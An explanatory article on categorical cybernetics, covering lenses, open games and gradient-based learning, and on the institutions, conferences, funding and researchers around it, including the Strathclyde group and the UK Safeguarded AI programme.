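# The institutions behind categorical cybernetics: their work, their funding and their ties to AI safety

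## What is categorical cybernetics, and who works on it?

Categorical cybernetics is a branch of applied mathematics. It uses category theory, the mathematics of how things compose, to describe systems that learn, choose or control through feedback, such as a neural network in training, a player in a game or a robot's controller. Jules Hedges, a mathematician and computer scientist, proposed the name in 2019, and much of the early work came from the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. The field is small, and its researchers have since spread across a handful of organisations. Some now work on AI safety with British public money.

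### Categories and composition

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Whenever an arrow f runs from A to B and an arrow g runs from B to C, there is a composite arrow from A to C, written g∘f and read "g after f". Composition must be associative, which means that in a chain of three arrows it makes no difference which neighbouring pair is joined first. Every object must also have an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. In the standard example, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories in the 1940s for use in topology. Applied category theory is the much later attempt to use them outside pure mathematics.

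The definition puts almost no restrictions on what the objects and arrows can be, and other mathematicians have teased category theorists about this for decades. The Topos Institute's *Categorical systems theory* (2021) repeats the joke that the subject is "abstract nonsense" and answers that it is "just general purpose".

A method is compositional if descriptions of a machine's components and a plan of how they connect are enough to compute a description of the whole machine. An engineer can then replace one component without redoing the analysis of the others. Many familiar properties fail this test. Two amplifiers, for example, can each be stable but become unstable when connected in a loop. In the CyberCat Institute's *What is Categorical Cybernetics?* (2022), Hedges adds two further benefits: models built this way resemble programs, which makes them easier to turn into software, and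 category theory gives researchers a disciplined way to compare models from different fields. Categorical cybernetics relies most on the last benefit, because its founding observation is that several kinds of feedback, studied in separate subjects, compose by the same rule.

### Lenses

An ordinary function runs one way, from input to output. Feedback needs a return path, and the arrow that has one is a lens. Each end of a lens carries two kinds of data, one for what travels forward and one for what comes back. In the definition that Matteo Capucci, then a doctoral student at Strathclyde, gave in his slides *From categorical systems theory to categorical cybernetics* (2022), a lens from (A⁺, A⁻) to (B⁺, B⁻) consists of two functions:

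- a forward part, f : A⁺ → B⁺
- a backward part, f♯ : A⁺ × B⁻ → A⁻

The backward part takes both the feedback and the original input. The input matters when one lens follows another. If f runs first and g second, the forward part of the composite sends an input a to g(f(a)). *Dependent Bayesian Lenses*, by Braithwaite and Hedges, presents the rule for the backward part, which sends a and a feedback signal s to f♯(a, g♯(f(a), s)). The signal passes back through g, using the value that g received, and then through f, using the value that f received.

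For example, suppose f squares its input and g multiplies its input by three. Their backward parts use the derivatives: f's multiplies the signal by 2x, where x was f's input, and g's multiplies it by three. If the input is 2, f turns it into 4 and g turns that into 12. A signal of 1 sent back from the far end passes through g first and becomes 3, then through f and becomes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

That second 12 is the derivative of 3x² at x = 2. It measures how sensitive the output is to the input, so if the input rises from 2 to 2.01, the output rises by about 12 times 0.01. The output is also 12 only by coincidence. Starting from 5, the output is 75 and the returning signal is 30. The chain rule from calculus gives the derivative of a composite function as a product of the derivatives of its parts. In categorical language, this means that turning functions into lenses respects composition. Composing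 two functions and then adding the backward part gives the same result as adding the backward parts first and then composing the lenses. The pattern also holds beyond single numbers. David Spivak of the Topos Institute uses the general version in *Compositional Dynamics in Learning and Mechanics* (2026), where a smooth map carries points forward and covectors, the general form of gradients, backward.

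Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients for training neural networks, is this backward pass through a long chain of lenses. Training also needs something to adjust, so suppose the multiplier 3 is an adjustable weight w. The multiplication lens turns 4 into 4w, so it now also sends feedback to w, and a signal of 1 returns to w as 4. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (Capucci, Gavranović and colleagues, 2021) treats gradient descent, the usual rule for adjusting weights, as one more lens. Its forward part passes the weight on unchanged. Its backward part replaces the weight p by p − α∇p, where ∇p is the returning signal and α is a step size. With α at 0.1, the multiplier falls from 3 to 2.6, and the output at the same input falls from 12 to 10.4, which counts as learning if the output measures an error.

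Much of the literature uses the term "optics" where this account uses "lenses". An optic is more general and has an explicit store that carries information from the forward part to the backward part. When a process can copy its data freely, optics and lenses give the same answers. Bruno Gavranović, another Strathclyde student at the time, warns in *Optics vs Lenses, Operationally* (2022) that this equivalence discards information about how the computation runs. For example, f(a) appears inside the backward part of the composition rule above, so a program that followed the formula literally would calculate the 4 again on the way back, while an optic can store it.

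### Players and controllers

A player in a game fits the same shape. Going forward, the player takes in an observation and makes a move. The rules of the game then send back a payoff for that move. The player's strategy is the adjustable part, as the weight was in the neural network. For a controller, the forward part takes a machine's current state and an action to the next state. The backward part takes the value of the next state, an estimate of how well things will go from there, and returns a value for the current one. If the step earns a reward of 2, the next state has value 10 and the controller discounts the future by a tenth, the current state's value is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. Planners and reinforcement-learning programs repeat this calculation until the values settle, a method called value iteration. Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto described it categorically in *Value Iteration is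 Optic Composition*, which appeared in the proceedings *Fifth International Conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT 2022)*, edited by Master and Lewis.

In their 2021 paper, Capucci and three colleagues, all then at Strathclyde, put learning and games into one framework. Their basic object is a process that interacts in two directions at once, with an environment on either side and a "controller" above it, which supplies parameters and receives feedback about them. For a neural network, the controller is gradient descent. Games were harder to fit in, because training a network requires only the signal for the output it produced, whereas a player in classical game theory must also know what outcome every other move would have produced. So Capucci and colleagues describe a player by a selection relation that determines which moves count as good, given a function from each possible move to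 its outcome. For an ordinary self-interested player, a move is good when no other would give them a better outcome.

Their worked example, which they call very simple, is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. With two separate agents, each maximising its own payoff, the only solution is for both players to defect. If a single agent instead makes both choices and maximises the sum of the payoffs, the solution is for both to cooperate. Game theorists needed no category theory to find either answer. The advantage of their approach is that the agents can change while the game stays fixed, whereas the earlier theory of "open games", from which the work descends, did not separate agents from their decisions.

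In a talk abstract on the Category Theory Zulip, an online forum for the field, Hedges gives a longer list of things that compose in this way, including database updates, state machine updates and Bayesian inference, where a model predicts observations going forward and revises beliefs about their causes going back. Toby St. Clere Smithe (2021), in *Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics*, proved that Bayesian updates compose as optics do, and offered this as an abstract justification for the two-way wiring that neuroscientists observe in the cortex. The link to the cortex is much more speculative than the mathematical result.

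In the 2020 forum discussion *Systems and Cybernetics*, James Fairbanks summed up the cybernetic approach as "everything is a lens if you squint". He thought lenses suited systems with an obvious direction, like a controller with feedback, and suggested a different tool for heat, which spreads through a material in all directions at once. David Jaz Myers replied that the two approaches were "not so obviously opposed", since one can translate between them. Spivak has since given a better answer to the heat example. He obtains a discrete form of the heat equation from particles that he wires together with lenses, though he has to add an energy function because the lenses alone don't describe the physics.

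### The name and the older movement

Capucci (2023) recalls in *A personal prospect of categorical cybernetics* that Hedges worked on compositional game theory for several years before naming the wider field, and moved to Glasgow the year after he named it. The original 2019 blog post defined cybernetics as "the control theory of complex systems". Hedges also includes learning and strategy because, in his view, they overlap heavily with control when studied categorically. Capucci similarly describes cybernetic systems as "systems with control mechanisms and interactive feedback". In practice the field is narrower than either definition. The CyberCat Institute, a non-profit that Hedges helped to found, describes it as a sub-field of applied category theory that concerns optimisation and control and relies on a small set of tools, chiefly optics and open games. Research on feedback that used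 other categorical tools would fit the 2019 definition but differ from what most of these researchers do.

The name was a deliberate and slightly provocative choice. Norbert Wiener launched cybernetics in the 1940s as a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Hedges, the movement went through a hype cycle in the 1960s and 1970s, claimed too much and fell apart, and "cybernetics" became a dirty word in academia. The CyberCat Institute's founders want to keep the movement's habit of crossing disciplines and its interest in practice as well as theory, whether in engineering, economics, ecology or politics. They also think the word is too cool to waste. They do not adopt the older movement's theories, and their mathematics comes from elsewhere.

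### Six organisations

| Organisation | Type | Place | Year founded | Main source of money | Role of categorical cybernetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Category Theory conferences | Annual academic conference | Moves each year | 2018 | Host institutions and sponsors | One topic among many |
| Mathematically Structured Programming group | University research group | University of Strathclyde, Glasgow | 2008 | The university and research grants | A strand pursued by name, mainly around Hedges |
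| CyberCat Institute | Non-profit | European Union | By 2022 | Companies that it starts | Central, and in its name |
| Topos Institute | Non-profit | Berkeley, California, with a UK arm | 2019 | Research grants and donations | Closely related work within a broader programme |
| Symbolica | Start-up | California | 2022 | Venture capital | Indirect, through categorical work on deep learning |
| Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) | Company limited by guarantee | Glasgow | 2024 | UK government research agency | Indirect, through staff from Strathclyde |

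Only Strathclyde's MSP Group and the CyberCat Institute have worked on categorical cybernetics under that name, and it was only ever part of the MSP Group's work. In November 2026 the group's home page gave its themes as type theory, logic and category theory, with no mention of cybernetics. Its *People* page now lists Hedges among the alumni. CyberCat remains committed to the subject, though it now describes its mission as "Governance and control for the age of AI".

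The Topos Institute and the conferences cover applied category theory broadly, as does Safeguarded AI, the programme that has paid for much of the recent work. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million effort to obtain mathematical guarantees about AI systems, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, on subjects from Petri nets (diagrams of concurrent processes) to the philosophy of applied category theory. Topos's UK arm leads one project and GLAIVE led another. None of the 22 has "cybernetics" in its title, and several are not category theory, so the programme's budget can't be treated as money for categorical cybernetics.

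GLAIVE is the youngest of the six. Company Record's *GLASGOW LAB FOR AI VERIFICATION LTD* dates its incorporation to 29 July 2024. Its ARIA project was a programming language built on category theory, which isn't closely related to the study of players and controllers, but the people are often the same. Renaissance Philanthropy's *A Structured Representation of Tactics for Machine-Assisted Theorem Proving* describes a later project on automated mathematics with a team of five: Hedges, Zanzi Mihejevs, Andre Videla and Dylan Braithwaite from GLAIVE, and Gavranović, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Strathclyde and then helped Symbolica to raise $31 million.

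## How did the Applied Category Theory conferences build a research community?

Each of the other five organisations has sent speakers or money to the annual Applied Category Theory conference (ACT). It began in 2018 as a school and workshop for invited guests in Leiden, the Netherlands. It now takes open submissions and runs a school for newcomers, and a journal and an online forum have developed around it. Volunteers do nearly all of the work.

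### From Leiden to Tallinn

According to the course notes *Lecture 2* (2018), five researchers organised the Leiden meeting: Bob Coecke and Joshua Tan of Oxford, Brendan Fong of MIT, Aleks Kissinger of Nijmegen and Martha Lewis of Amsterdam. Applied category theorists had met in the previous six months at Riverside in California and at NIST, the US standards agency. According to the Lorentz Center's *Applied Category Theory*, the Leiden organisers aimed to reuse concepts from one science in another and to create a more cohesive community, "especially among early-stage researchers". They planned for 60 people and left most of the time for discussion.

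In October 2018, the announcement *Applied Category Theory 2019* (2018) launched an annual conference and school, following a "successful invitation-only pilot" in Leiden. Oxford hosted the first open edition in July 2019. A week after the event, John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, estimated in *Applied Category Theory 2019 Talks* (2019) that about 120 people had attended. Baez and Coecke (2020) later gave a figure of about 150 in *Proceedings Applied Category Theory 2019*.

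The pandemic moved the 2020 conference from MIT to online. *Proceedings of the 3rd Annual International Applied Category Theory Conference 2020* (2021) cites as a benefit that people from more parts of the world could take part, and the next four hosts all kept an online option. Attendance and submissions peaked at Strathclyde in 2022, when Master and Lewis, who chaired the programme committee, reported more of both than at any earlier edition.

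| Year | Host | Submissions | Accepted for presentation | Papers in proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Lorentz Center, Leiden | By invitation | – | – |
| 2019 | Oxford | 70 | – | 16 |
| 2020 | MIT (online) | – | – | – |
| 2021 | Cambridge | – | 51 | – |
| 2022 | Strathclyde | 97 | 59 | 24 |
| 2023 | Maryland | 81 | 59 | 18 |
| 2024 | Oxford | 72 | 49 | 16 |
| 2025 | Florida | 50 | 32 | 7 |
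| 2026 | Tallinn | – | 56 | 12 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the chairs' prefaces to *Proceedings of the Sixth International Conference on Applied Category Theory 2023* (Staton and Vasilakopoulou, 2023) and *Proceedings Seventh International Conference on Applied Category Theory 2024* (Johnson and Myers, 2025). At the community meeting of ACT 2025 (2025), the chairs told members that submissions were on a "downward trend", though they had expected a low number that year for exceptional reasons. Florida was a difficult venue for some. The organisers addressed the state's political climate and laws in an LGBTQ+ statement in ACT 2025's *8th International Conference on Applied Category Theory*, and some speakers had to send recordings because of visa problems.

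The fall seems to have reversed in 2026. *ACT 2026* (2026), a digest of the official list on the private website wal.sh, shows 56 accepted contributions with submission numbers as high as 97, though some of those numbers may belong to abstracts that nobody completed. The Tallinn organisers still expected only about 110 participants, fewer than either estimate for Oxford in 2019.

A steering committee of six chooses the hosts, and in June 2026 it was already planning the 2028 conference. Its members are Baez, Coecke, David Spivak of the Topos Institute, Dorette Pronk, Michael Johnson and Simona Paoli. A separate programme committee reviews the submissions, and its membership changes almost completely from year to year. Of the 39 people who served in 2025, only two had also served in 2024.

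### Papers, talks and reviewing

Authors can submit a paper of up to 12 pages or an abstract of one or two pages. The abstract is for a talk only, often about work published elsewhere. Since 2022 authors have also been able to propose a software demonstration. Three committee members review each submission knowing who wrote it, and authors cannot reply to the reviews before the decision.

The committee accepted between 61% and 73% of submissions for presentation in each year from 2022 to 2025, so getting a talk is not especially hard. Selection for the proceedings was stricter in 2025, when the committee accepted seven of 17 papers and gave some of the others a talk instead. Otherwise, the small number of published papers is a poor guide to quality, because many authors prefer journals.

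Early editions also favoured younger researchers. In 2019 Baez and Coecke had no invited speakers in the usual sense and gave the longer talks to people whose submissions stood out, but in 2025 the steering committee asked for outside speakers. Most editions also have an industry session, where people who use category theory in companies describe their work. It had ten talks in 2022, nine in 2023 and five in 2024.

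The proceedings appear in Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science (EPTCS), a free-to-read series run by academics. For 2026 the chairs added a track for papers on teaching and communication, with its own three reviewers. This caused a long argument in the forum thread *ACT 2026* (Baez, 2025). Elena Di Lavore, a member of the programme committee, complained that nobody had told her about the track before the public announcement. After an open letter, the steering committee kept the track but moved its papers to a companion volume. It also promised a written policy on consultation before anyone adds another track.

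The quarrel was partly about ACT's reputation. Paweł Sobociński, the host in Tallinn, wrote in the thread that, judging by what colleagues told him, ACT had not established itself well as a quality venue. He did not want an ACT paper to become a "CV red flag". That would hurt early-career researchers most, the group the Leiden organisers had particularly wanted to help.

Papers written by AI made this harder. The chairs knew of only one obvious case in 2025. Jules Hedges had always assumed that authors probably knew what they were talking about, but in 2026 he started reviewing with the expectation that half of the papers he reviewed would be fake. It turned out better than he had feared. But Nathanael Arkor, who had a talk at the conference, was certain that a language model had written one of the accepted submissions. Matteo Capucci, a member of the programme committee, wanted it rejected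 because it didn't seem to make sense to anyone in the discussion. ACT had no policy on the use of AI, and in June Baez said that the steering committee was looking into the matter.

### The Adjoint School

The Adjoint School gives people who know some category theory a research problem, a mentor and an audience. It is older than the open conference. The first school began in January 2018 and ended with a research week in Leiden just before the workshop. Its reading phase copied the Kan Extension Seminars, an earlier online course, according to ILLC's *Applied Category Theory 2018 Adjoint School*. The organisers assigned four participants to each of four mentors, including Baez and Sobociński (*The Adjoint School*, 2017).

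The format has changed little since. Strong undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and people outside universities can apply, and applications close in December. In 2025 there were 100 applications for 16 places. Successful applicants join a team of four or five on one project, with a mentor and at least one teaching assistant.

For the next four or five months the teams meet online to read papers that the mentors have chosen. *Applied Category Theory 2021 Adjoint School* (2021) describes how study groups work through a paper and students send in written responses. Two students then present the paper to the whole school, lead the discussion and turn their presentation into a post for the *n*-Category Café, a group blog. The reading gives each team the background for an open problem.

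The teams then spend a week together in the host city, working on their projects with their mentors. Afterwards, the students attend the conference and give a talk on their results. One of the organisers describes the same sequence for Tallinn in *Adjoint School 2026* (Dauz, 2025), with two assigned papers for each team. A newcomer can therefore go from a first reading list to a conference talk in about six months.

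Baez and Coecke wrote that many of the 2019 groups produced publications. One participant's notes from the first school became *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018), an introduction to the field. In *Adjoint School 2025*, Baez (2024) said that a lot of the applied category theorists he knew had started at the school, though he was advertising it. One of the four projects in 2025 was on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, so the school has also led students towards the subject matter of categorical cybernetics.

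### A journal and a forum

The 2018 announcement also named a new journal for the field, *Compositionality*. It is "diamond open access", meaning neither authors nor readers pay. The academics who ran the journal also ran the conference. The proceedings have appeared in EPTCS since 2019, although *Compositionality* had seemed the natural place for them.

Baez explains that applied category theory mixes two academic cultures. Computer scientists often treat a conference paper as a serious publication, while mathematicians generally don't. Some editors of *Compositionality*, mainly mathematicians, argued that relying on reviews fit for a 12-page conference paper would lower the journal's standards. Under the plan for 2026, a compromise that Baez called "ungainly", EPTCS would publish the accepted research papers, and the chairs would invite longer versions of the best ones for *Compositionality*,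 which would referee them again.

In April 2020, the organisers of a seminar series at Riverside sent their audience to the new Category Theory Zulip for discussion after talks such as *Open games* (Hedges, 2020). Three months later ACT went online, and its participants could talk on the forum. From 2022 to 2024 the hosts streamed every talk and ran a simultaneous discussion of it on Zulip. Between conferences, people also use the forum for announcements and arguments, and Capucci's website has a public archive of it.

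The forum's importance is now in dispute. In March 2026 Hedges wrote that most of the ACT community seemed to talk there, and that it was a problem if Baez was the only steering committee member who read it regularly. Baez replied that most of the community might once have talked there, but that very few people from Topos, its UK arm or the Safeguarded AI project still posted. He guessed that many were too busy and already had enough colleagues to talk to. He no longer knew of any public forum that would reach most of the people who attend ACT.

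### Who pays

ACT can be very cheap to run when a university lends its rooms. Hedges recalled a budget of about $11,000 for 2022, mostly for doctoral students' travel. The rooms were free, participants bought their own lunch, and registration cost £20. Registration was free in 2023 because NIST and the University of Florida covered it, Baez (2023) told participants in *ACT 2023*. For Oxford in 2024, Staton (2024) listed student places from £30 in *ACT and MFPS 2024 Call for Participation*.

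The Tallinn conference was much more expensive. Sobociński projected costs of about €62,000, including €6,600 for rooms, and expected only 80 people to pay because the school's students and tutors attended for free. He hoped for a donation of €30,000, which would cut the cost per paying participant from about €775 to €400. Bruno Gavranović complained that the fee was approaching that of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference with thousands of participants. Sobociński answered that he knew of no other five-day conference this cheap that included catering and a dinner.

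The sponsors have changed from year to year:

- In 2022 they included Huawei, the Topos Institute, the quantum software company Cambridge Quantum and Protocol Labs, a technology company that called category theory a "high-leverage way to level up research".
- In 2023 NIST and Florida were joined by the AI company DeepMind, two mathematics institutes and several smaller companies.
- In 2024 they included Symbolica, Topos and the CyberCat Institute, as well as Oxford.
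- In 2025 there were only two, a Florida engineering department and the quantum computing company Quantinuum, according to Hadzihasanovic and Pacaud Lemay (2026), in *Proceedings Eighth International Conference on Applied Category Theory*.
- In 2026 the City of Tallinn supported the conference, as the hosts noted in TalTech's *9th International Conference on Applied Category Theory (ACT) 2026*.

The Adjoint School raises its own money. Its supporters in 2025 were the Topos Institute, the ACT organisers and a group at Amazon Web Services. Topos's *Community building* lists the school among the projects that it helps to run or whose students it supports.

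### How much of it was cybernetics, and how much was AI?

Toby Smithe gave his talk "Cyber Kittens" online on 7 July 2020, the year after Hedges proposed the name "categorical cybernetics". His examples included active inference, a theory in which an agent acts and perceives to keep its predictions accurate, and variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress data and reconstruct it. In the discussion thread *July 7* (Perrone, 2020), a listener asked whether the aim was to build more complex agents of this kind. Smithe said he would rather reduce complexity by breaking big, hard-to-understand systems into smaller ones he could follow. He wanted to know how simple parts, like the repeated circuits of the cortex, make up a complicated agent, and how self-sustaining systems join to form larger ones such as corporations. He also had a more distant hope, a more "self-sustaining" society.

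The 2021 conference had the foundational paper by Capucci and colleagues, and the editors of the *Proceedings of the Fourth International Conference on Applied Category Theory* (2022) listed machine learning, game theory and cybernetics among that year's many topics. The titles of later papers give a rough idea of what came next:

| Proceedings | Papers | On lenses, optics, games, learning or control | On machine learning |
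|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24 | 8 | 2 |
| 2024 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column counts papers broadly, since four of the eight papers in 2022 are about the mathematics of optics and lenses, not about any system that learns or chooses. "Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics", by Hedges and Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), is the only paper in the table with the field's name in its title.

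Most talks never become proceedings papers, so these counts leave out much of the programme. The 2026 list also has 44 talks, seven of them on lenses and related tools or on control and agents. Hedges, Dylan Braithwaite and Zanzi Mihejevs gave two of those seven, including one on a programming language for lenses. Only two of the 44 talks have AI or deep learning in their titles, and a third is about policies for agents. These figures show no sign that AI's share of the programme had risen by 2025 or 2026, although Baez by then counted Topos, its UK arm and Safeguarded AI among the main employers of applied category theorists.

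## What did the Strathclyde group contribute, and where did its members go?

Many of the people developing categorical cybernetics worked or studied in the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) Group at the University of Strathclyde in 2022, when it hosted the largest Applied Category Theory conference. They contributed the field's theory of games and part of its theory of learning. The group is still active but now publishes mainly on its older subjects. Most of the cybernetics researchers now work elsewhere, several of them at the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE).

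### A group of programming-language theorists

The group dates from 1 July 2008, and Neil Ghani was one of its founders, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Mathematically Structured Programming Group People*. It mainly studies the mathematics behind programming languages, especially type theory. A type specifies what kind of thing an expression is, such as a number or a piece of text. The group is interested in richer systems, where a type can also refer to values. A program can then require "a list of exactly three numbers", and the computer will reject any code that might supply four. Conor McBride, a long-standing member, works on such languages and on bringing their features to Haskell, a functional language, in which programs consist mostly of mathematical functions.

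The Mathematically Structured Programming Group used category theory to describe data types years before applying it to games. Its *Older news* for 2014 includes a reading group on homotopy type theory, which connects types with the geometry of shapes, and a workshop on category theory in computer science. The group's past grants were on similar topics. Ghani and McBride held "Homotopy Type Theory: Programming and Verification", and McBride also held "Haskell Types with Added Value".

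The money for cybernetics went largely to doctoral students. The University of Strathclyde's *Dr Jules Hedges* lists four projects, with dates but no amounts:

| Project | Source of money | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Matteo Capucci's doctorate | Doctoral training programme in mathematics | January 2020 – January 2024 |
| Dylan Braithwaite's doctorate | Industrial studentship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder | January 2021 – January 2026 |
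| Bayesian inference for complex systems (also Braithwaite) | National Physical Laboratory | January 2021 – January 2025 |
| Compositional free energy (a doctoral studentship) | Verses | January 2024 – January 2027 |

The neuroscientist Karl Friston was chief scientist of the AI company Verses in early 2025 (Baez, 2025, *Category Theorists in AI*). Verses had also hired Toby Smithe, who proved that Bayesian updates compose in the same way as optics.

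The group has not shrunk much since those researchers began to leave. In December 2025 the Mathematically Structured Programming (MSP) Group listed eight academic staff and 16 doctoral students, compared with nine and 18 in the University of Strathclyde's older listing, *Mathematically structured programming*. It has since hired another lecturer, Axel Ljungström, and taken on two more students. It also organised four conferences between April and June 2025. But the five latest papers in its *Recent MSP publications* are about infinite ordinal numbers and data structures such as lists, trees and graphs, not games or learning.

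### Open games

Ghani, Hedges and two economists, Viktor Winschel and Philipp Zahn, introduced open games in *Compositional game theory*, first posted in 2016. Hedges joined Ghani in Glasgow in 2020, and the group then became the centre of work on open games.

Game theorists usually write down a whole game at once, with every player, move and payoff. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. If they add a player or change one player's options, they have to redo the analysis. Ghani and his co-authors wanted to build large games out of small ones. This is difficult because a player's best move depends on the rest of the game, so a fragment has no equilibrium of its own.

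Their solution was to describe how each fragment would behave in any surroundings. An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) receives an observation from X and sends out a move in Y. A result in R then comes back, and the game passes a value in S to whatever came before it. It has four parts:

- a set Σ of strategies
- a play function, P : Σ × X → Y, which gives the move
- a coplay function, C : Σ × X × R → S, which gives the value to pass back
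- a best-response function B, which takes a context and a current strategy and returns the set of best replies

For any fixed strategy, play and coplay together make a lens. Adding the best-response function makes it a game. The game's context is a pair (x, k), where x is the observation and k : Y → R gives the result of each possible move. A strategy is in equilibrium in that context if it is one of the best replies to itself. The best replies don't depend on the current strategy when there is only one player, but they do when there are several, since each player replies to what the others are doing.

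Now suppose that a second open game follows the first. The second takes the first one's moves as its observations and ends in (Z, Q). A strategy for the composite is a pair (σ₁, σ₂), one for each game, and the lenses compose by the usual rule. If the composite's context is (x, k), where k now goes from Z to Q, each game gets a context of its own:

- The second game observes the move that the first one actually makes, y = P₁(σ₁, x), and keeps the same k.
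- The first game observes x, and its result function is k₁(y) = C₂(σ₂, y, k(P₂(σ₂, y))).

The formula for k₁ gives what the first game would get back from the resulting outcome if it made move y and the second game responded with its current strategy σ₂. A new pair of strategies is a best reply for the composite exactly when each strategy is a best reply in its own game's context. Equilibrium for the composite therefore means that neither game can do better by changing its strategy while the other's stays fixed, which is Nash's condition.

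### A worked example

A baker is thinking of opening a shop in a town that already has one. If the newcomer opens, the established baker can keep prices as they are or cut them:

| Newcomer | Established baker | Newcomer's payoff | Established baker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens | Keeps prices | 2 | 2 |
| Opens | Cuts prices | −1 | 0 |
| Stays away | Either plan | 0 | 5 |

The newcomer's decision is the first open game. The second contains the established baker, who sees the newcomer's decision and replies. This second game sends both moves forward and gets both payoffs back. The established baker's payoff determines the best reply, and the coplay function passes the newcomer's payoff back to the newcomer.

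If the established baker plans to keep prices, the newcomer's result function k₁ gives 2 for opening and 0 for staying away, so opening is best. After the newcomer opens, the established baker earns 2 by keeping prices and 0 by cutting them, so keeping them is best. The pair "open, keep prices" is therefore an equilibrium.

If the established baker instead plans to cut prices when the newcomer opens, k₁ gives −1 for opening and 0 for staying away, so the newcomer stays away. The established baker then gets 5 under either plan and has no reason to change it, so "stay away, cut prices" is also an equilibrium. The other two pairs are not equilibria, because the newcomer would rather stay away if the plan is to cut prices and open if it isn't.

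The second equilibrium rests on an empty threat, because the established baker would lose 2 points by cutting prices if the newcomer did open. Game theorists often exclude such cases by requiring every plan to make sense after every possible move, including moves that nobody makes. The composition rule checks the second game only after the move actually made in the first, so it accepts this equilibrium. This is consistent with the standard theory, in which both pairs are Nash equilibria, but an economist who wants the stricter test needs a different rule.

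The same method covers players who move simultaneously. The modeller puts two open games side by side, and each player's result function holds the other's current move fixed.

Open games let the modeller swap parts. The established baker could be replaced by two partners who must agree on prices, without changing the newcomer's half of the model. It is less clear that open games make equilibria easier to find, because the rule only tests a given set of strategies, and somebody still has to search for the sets that pass. Ten players with four strategies each have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and building the model from parts doesn't reduce that number.

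### From decisions to players

Open games also had no real notion of a player. They treated each decision separately, even when one person made several. Suppose someone sets two switches and earns 2 if both are up, 1 if both are down and 0 otherwise. They would put both up if they chose the two positions together. But if each switch is a separate open game, having both down is also an equilibrium, because moving either one alone cuts the payoff from 1 to 0.

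Capucci, Ghani, Jérémy Ledent and Fredrik Nordvall Forsberg took up the problem in *Translating extensive form games to open games with agency* (2021). An extensive form game is a tree of moves, like the bakers' game, and the same player may move at many points. In *Games with players*, a group seminar that April, Capucci (2021) presented open games with players as a step "towards categorical foundations of cybernetics". He credited most of the ideas to the group and said he had "just packaged them together with a bow". The foundational paper on categorical cybernetics, with its separate layer for agents, followed two weeks later. Capucci (2022) was still working on the problem a year later, in a seminar called *Strategic games as cybernetic systems*, which he began with "the issue with open games" and ended with a new approach to Nash equilibria.

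Hedges meanwhile extended the original theory with co-authors. *Bayesian open games* (2023), with Joe Bolt and Zahn, covers players who hold beliefs about information they lack. A 2021 paper with Elena Di Lavore and Paweł Sobociński covers games on networks, where a player's payoff depends on their neighbours' moves. In *Composing games into complex institutions* (2023), Seth Frey, Hedges, Joshua Tan and Zahn proposed using open games to design and compare real institutions, which is closer to what the founders of categorical cybernetics had in mind.

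### What the doctoral students added on learning

Bruno Gavranović was working on machine learning at Strathclyde before Hedges arrived. He wrote *Categorical foundations of gradient-based learning* (2021) with Geoffrey Cruttwell, Ghani, Paul Wilson and Fabio Zanasi. The paper uses lenses with adjustable parameters to describe the whole training process, including the measure of error. It covers both plain gradient descent and more elaborate rules for changing the weights, such as Adam, which adapts the size of each step to earlier gradients.

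The method works in any category where every arrow has a suitable backward derivative, so it also applies to circuits that handle only 0s and 1s. For these circuits, the derivative records whether flipping an input would flip the output. For an AND gate with inputs a and b, flipping a matters exactly when b is 1, so the derivative with respect to a is b. Gavranović and his co-authors also wrote a Python implementation. Their main result was a common description of existing methods, and they did not offer a better way to train large networks.

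Another student, Riu Rodríguez Sakamoto, described value iteration categorically with Hedges before finishing a thesis on control and reinforcement learning in 2025. Their later work includes what the CyberCat Institute calls the "RL lens", which they used to understand algorithms such as Q-learning. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience, without a model of the environment.

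André Videla worked on software. His *Container Morphisms for Composable Interactive Systems* (2024) uses containers, a description of data types that Ghani had worked on long before open games, to describe a program's interface. Each container specifies the requests a program accepts and the kind of response that each one gets. A weather service, for example, might answer a request for the temperature with a number and a request for a forecast with text. An arrow between two containers translates requests in one direction and responses in the other. It could turn a customer's question into a database query, and the resulting rows into a readable answer. Such an arrow is a lens in which the type of the response depends on the request. Videla supplied proofs that a computer can check, which connects the group's cybernetics to its older interest in type theory.

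### Where they went

| Person | At Strathclyde | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Ghani | Professor and co-founder of the group | Symbolica, an AI start-up; at GLAIVE by February 2025 |
| Jules Hedges | Chancellor's Fellow, from 2020; among the alumni by December 2025 | Co-founder of the CyberCat Institute and of 20squares, a start-up that models incentives; at GLAIVE by February 2025 |
| Bruno Gavranović | Doctoral student, from 2019; passed his examination in September 2023 | Symbolica; later on a project with GLAIVE |
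| Matteo Capucci | Doctoral student, from 2020 | Independent researcher with a Safeguarded AI project of his own |
| André Videla | Doctoral student | GLAIVE, where he is a director |
| Dylan Braithwaite | Doctoral student, funded from 2021 | GLAIVE |
| Zanzi Mihejevs | Not on the group's list of staff, students or alumni | Joint leader of GLAIVE's Safeguarded AI project |

The departures were more gradual than they appear in the table. The group still listed Capucci, Videla and Braithwaite as doctoral students in December 2025, although all three had been working elsewhere for some time. Ghani wrote a paper on tree-shaped data with two members of the group as late as July 2026. Hedges held the fellowship at Strathclyde while co-founding the CyberCat Institute and 20squares, according to the Foresight Institute's *Jules Hedges*.

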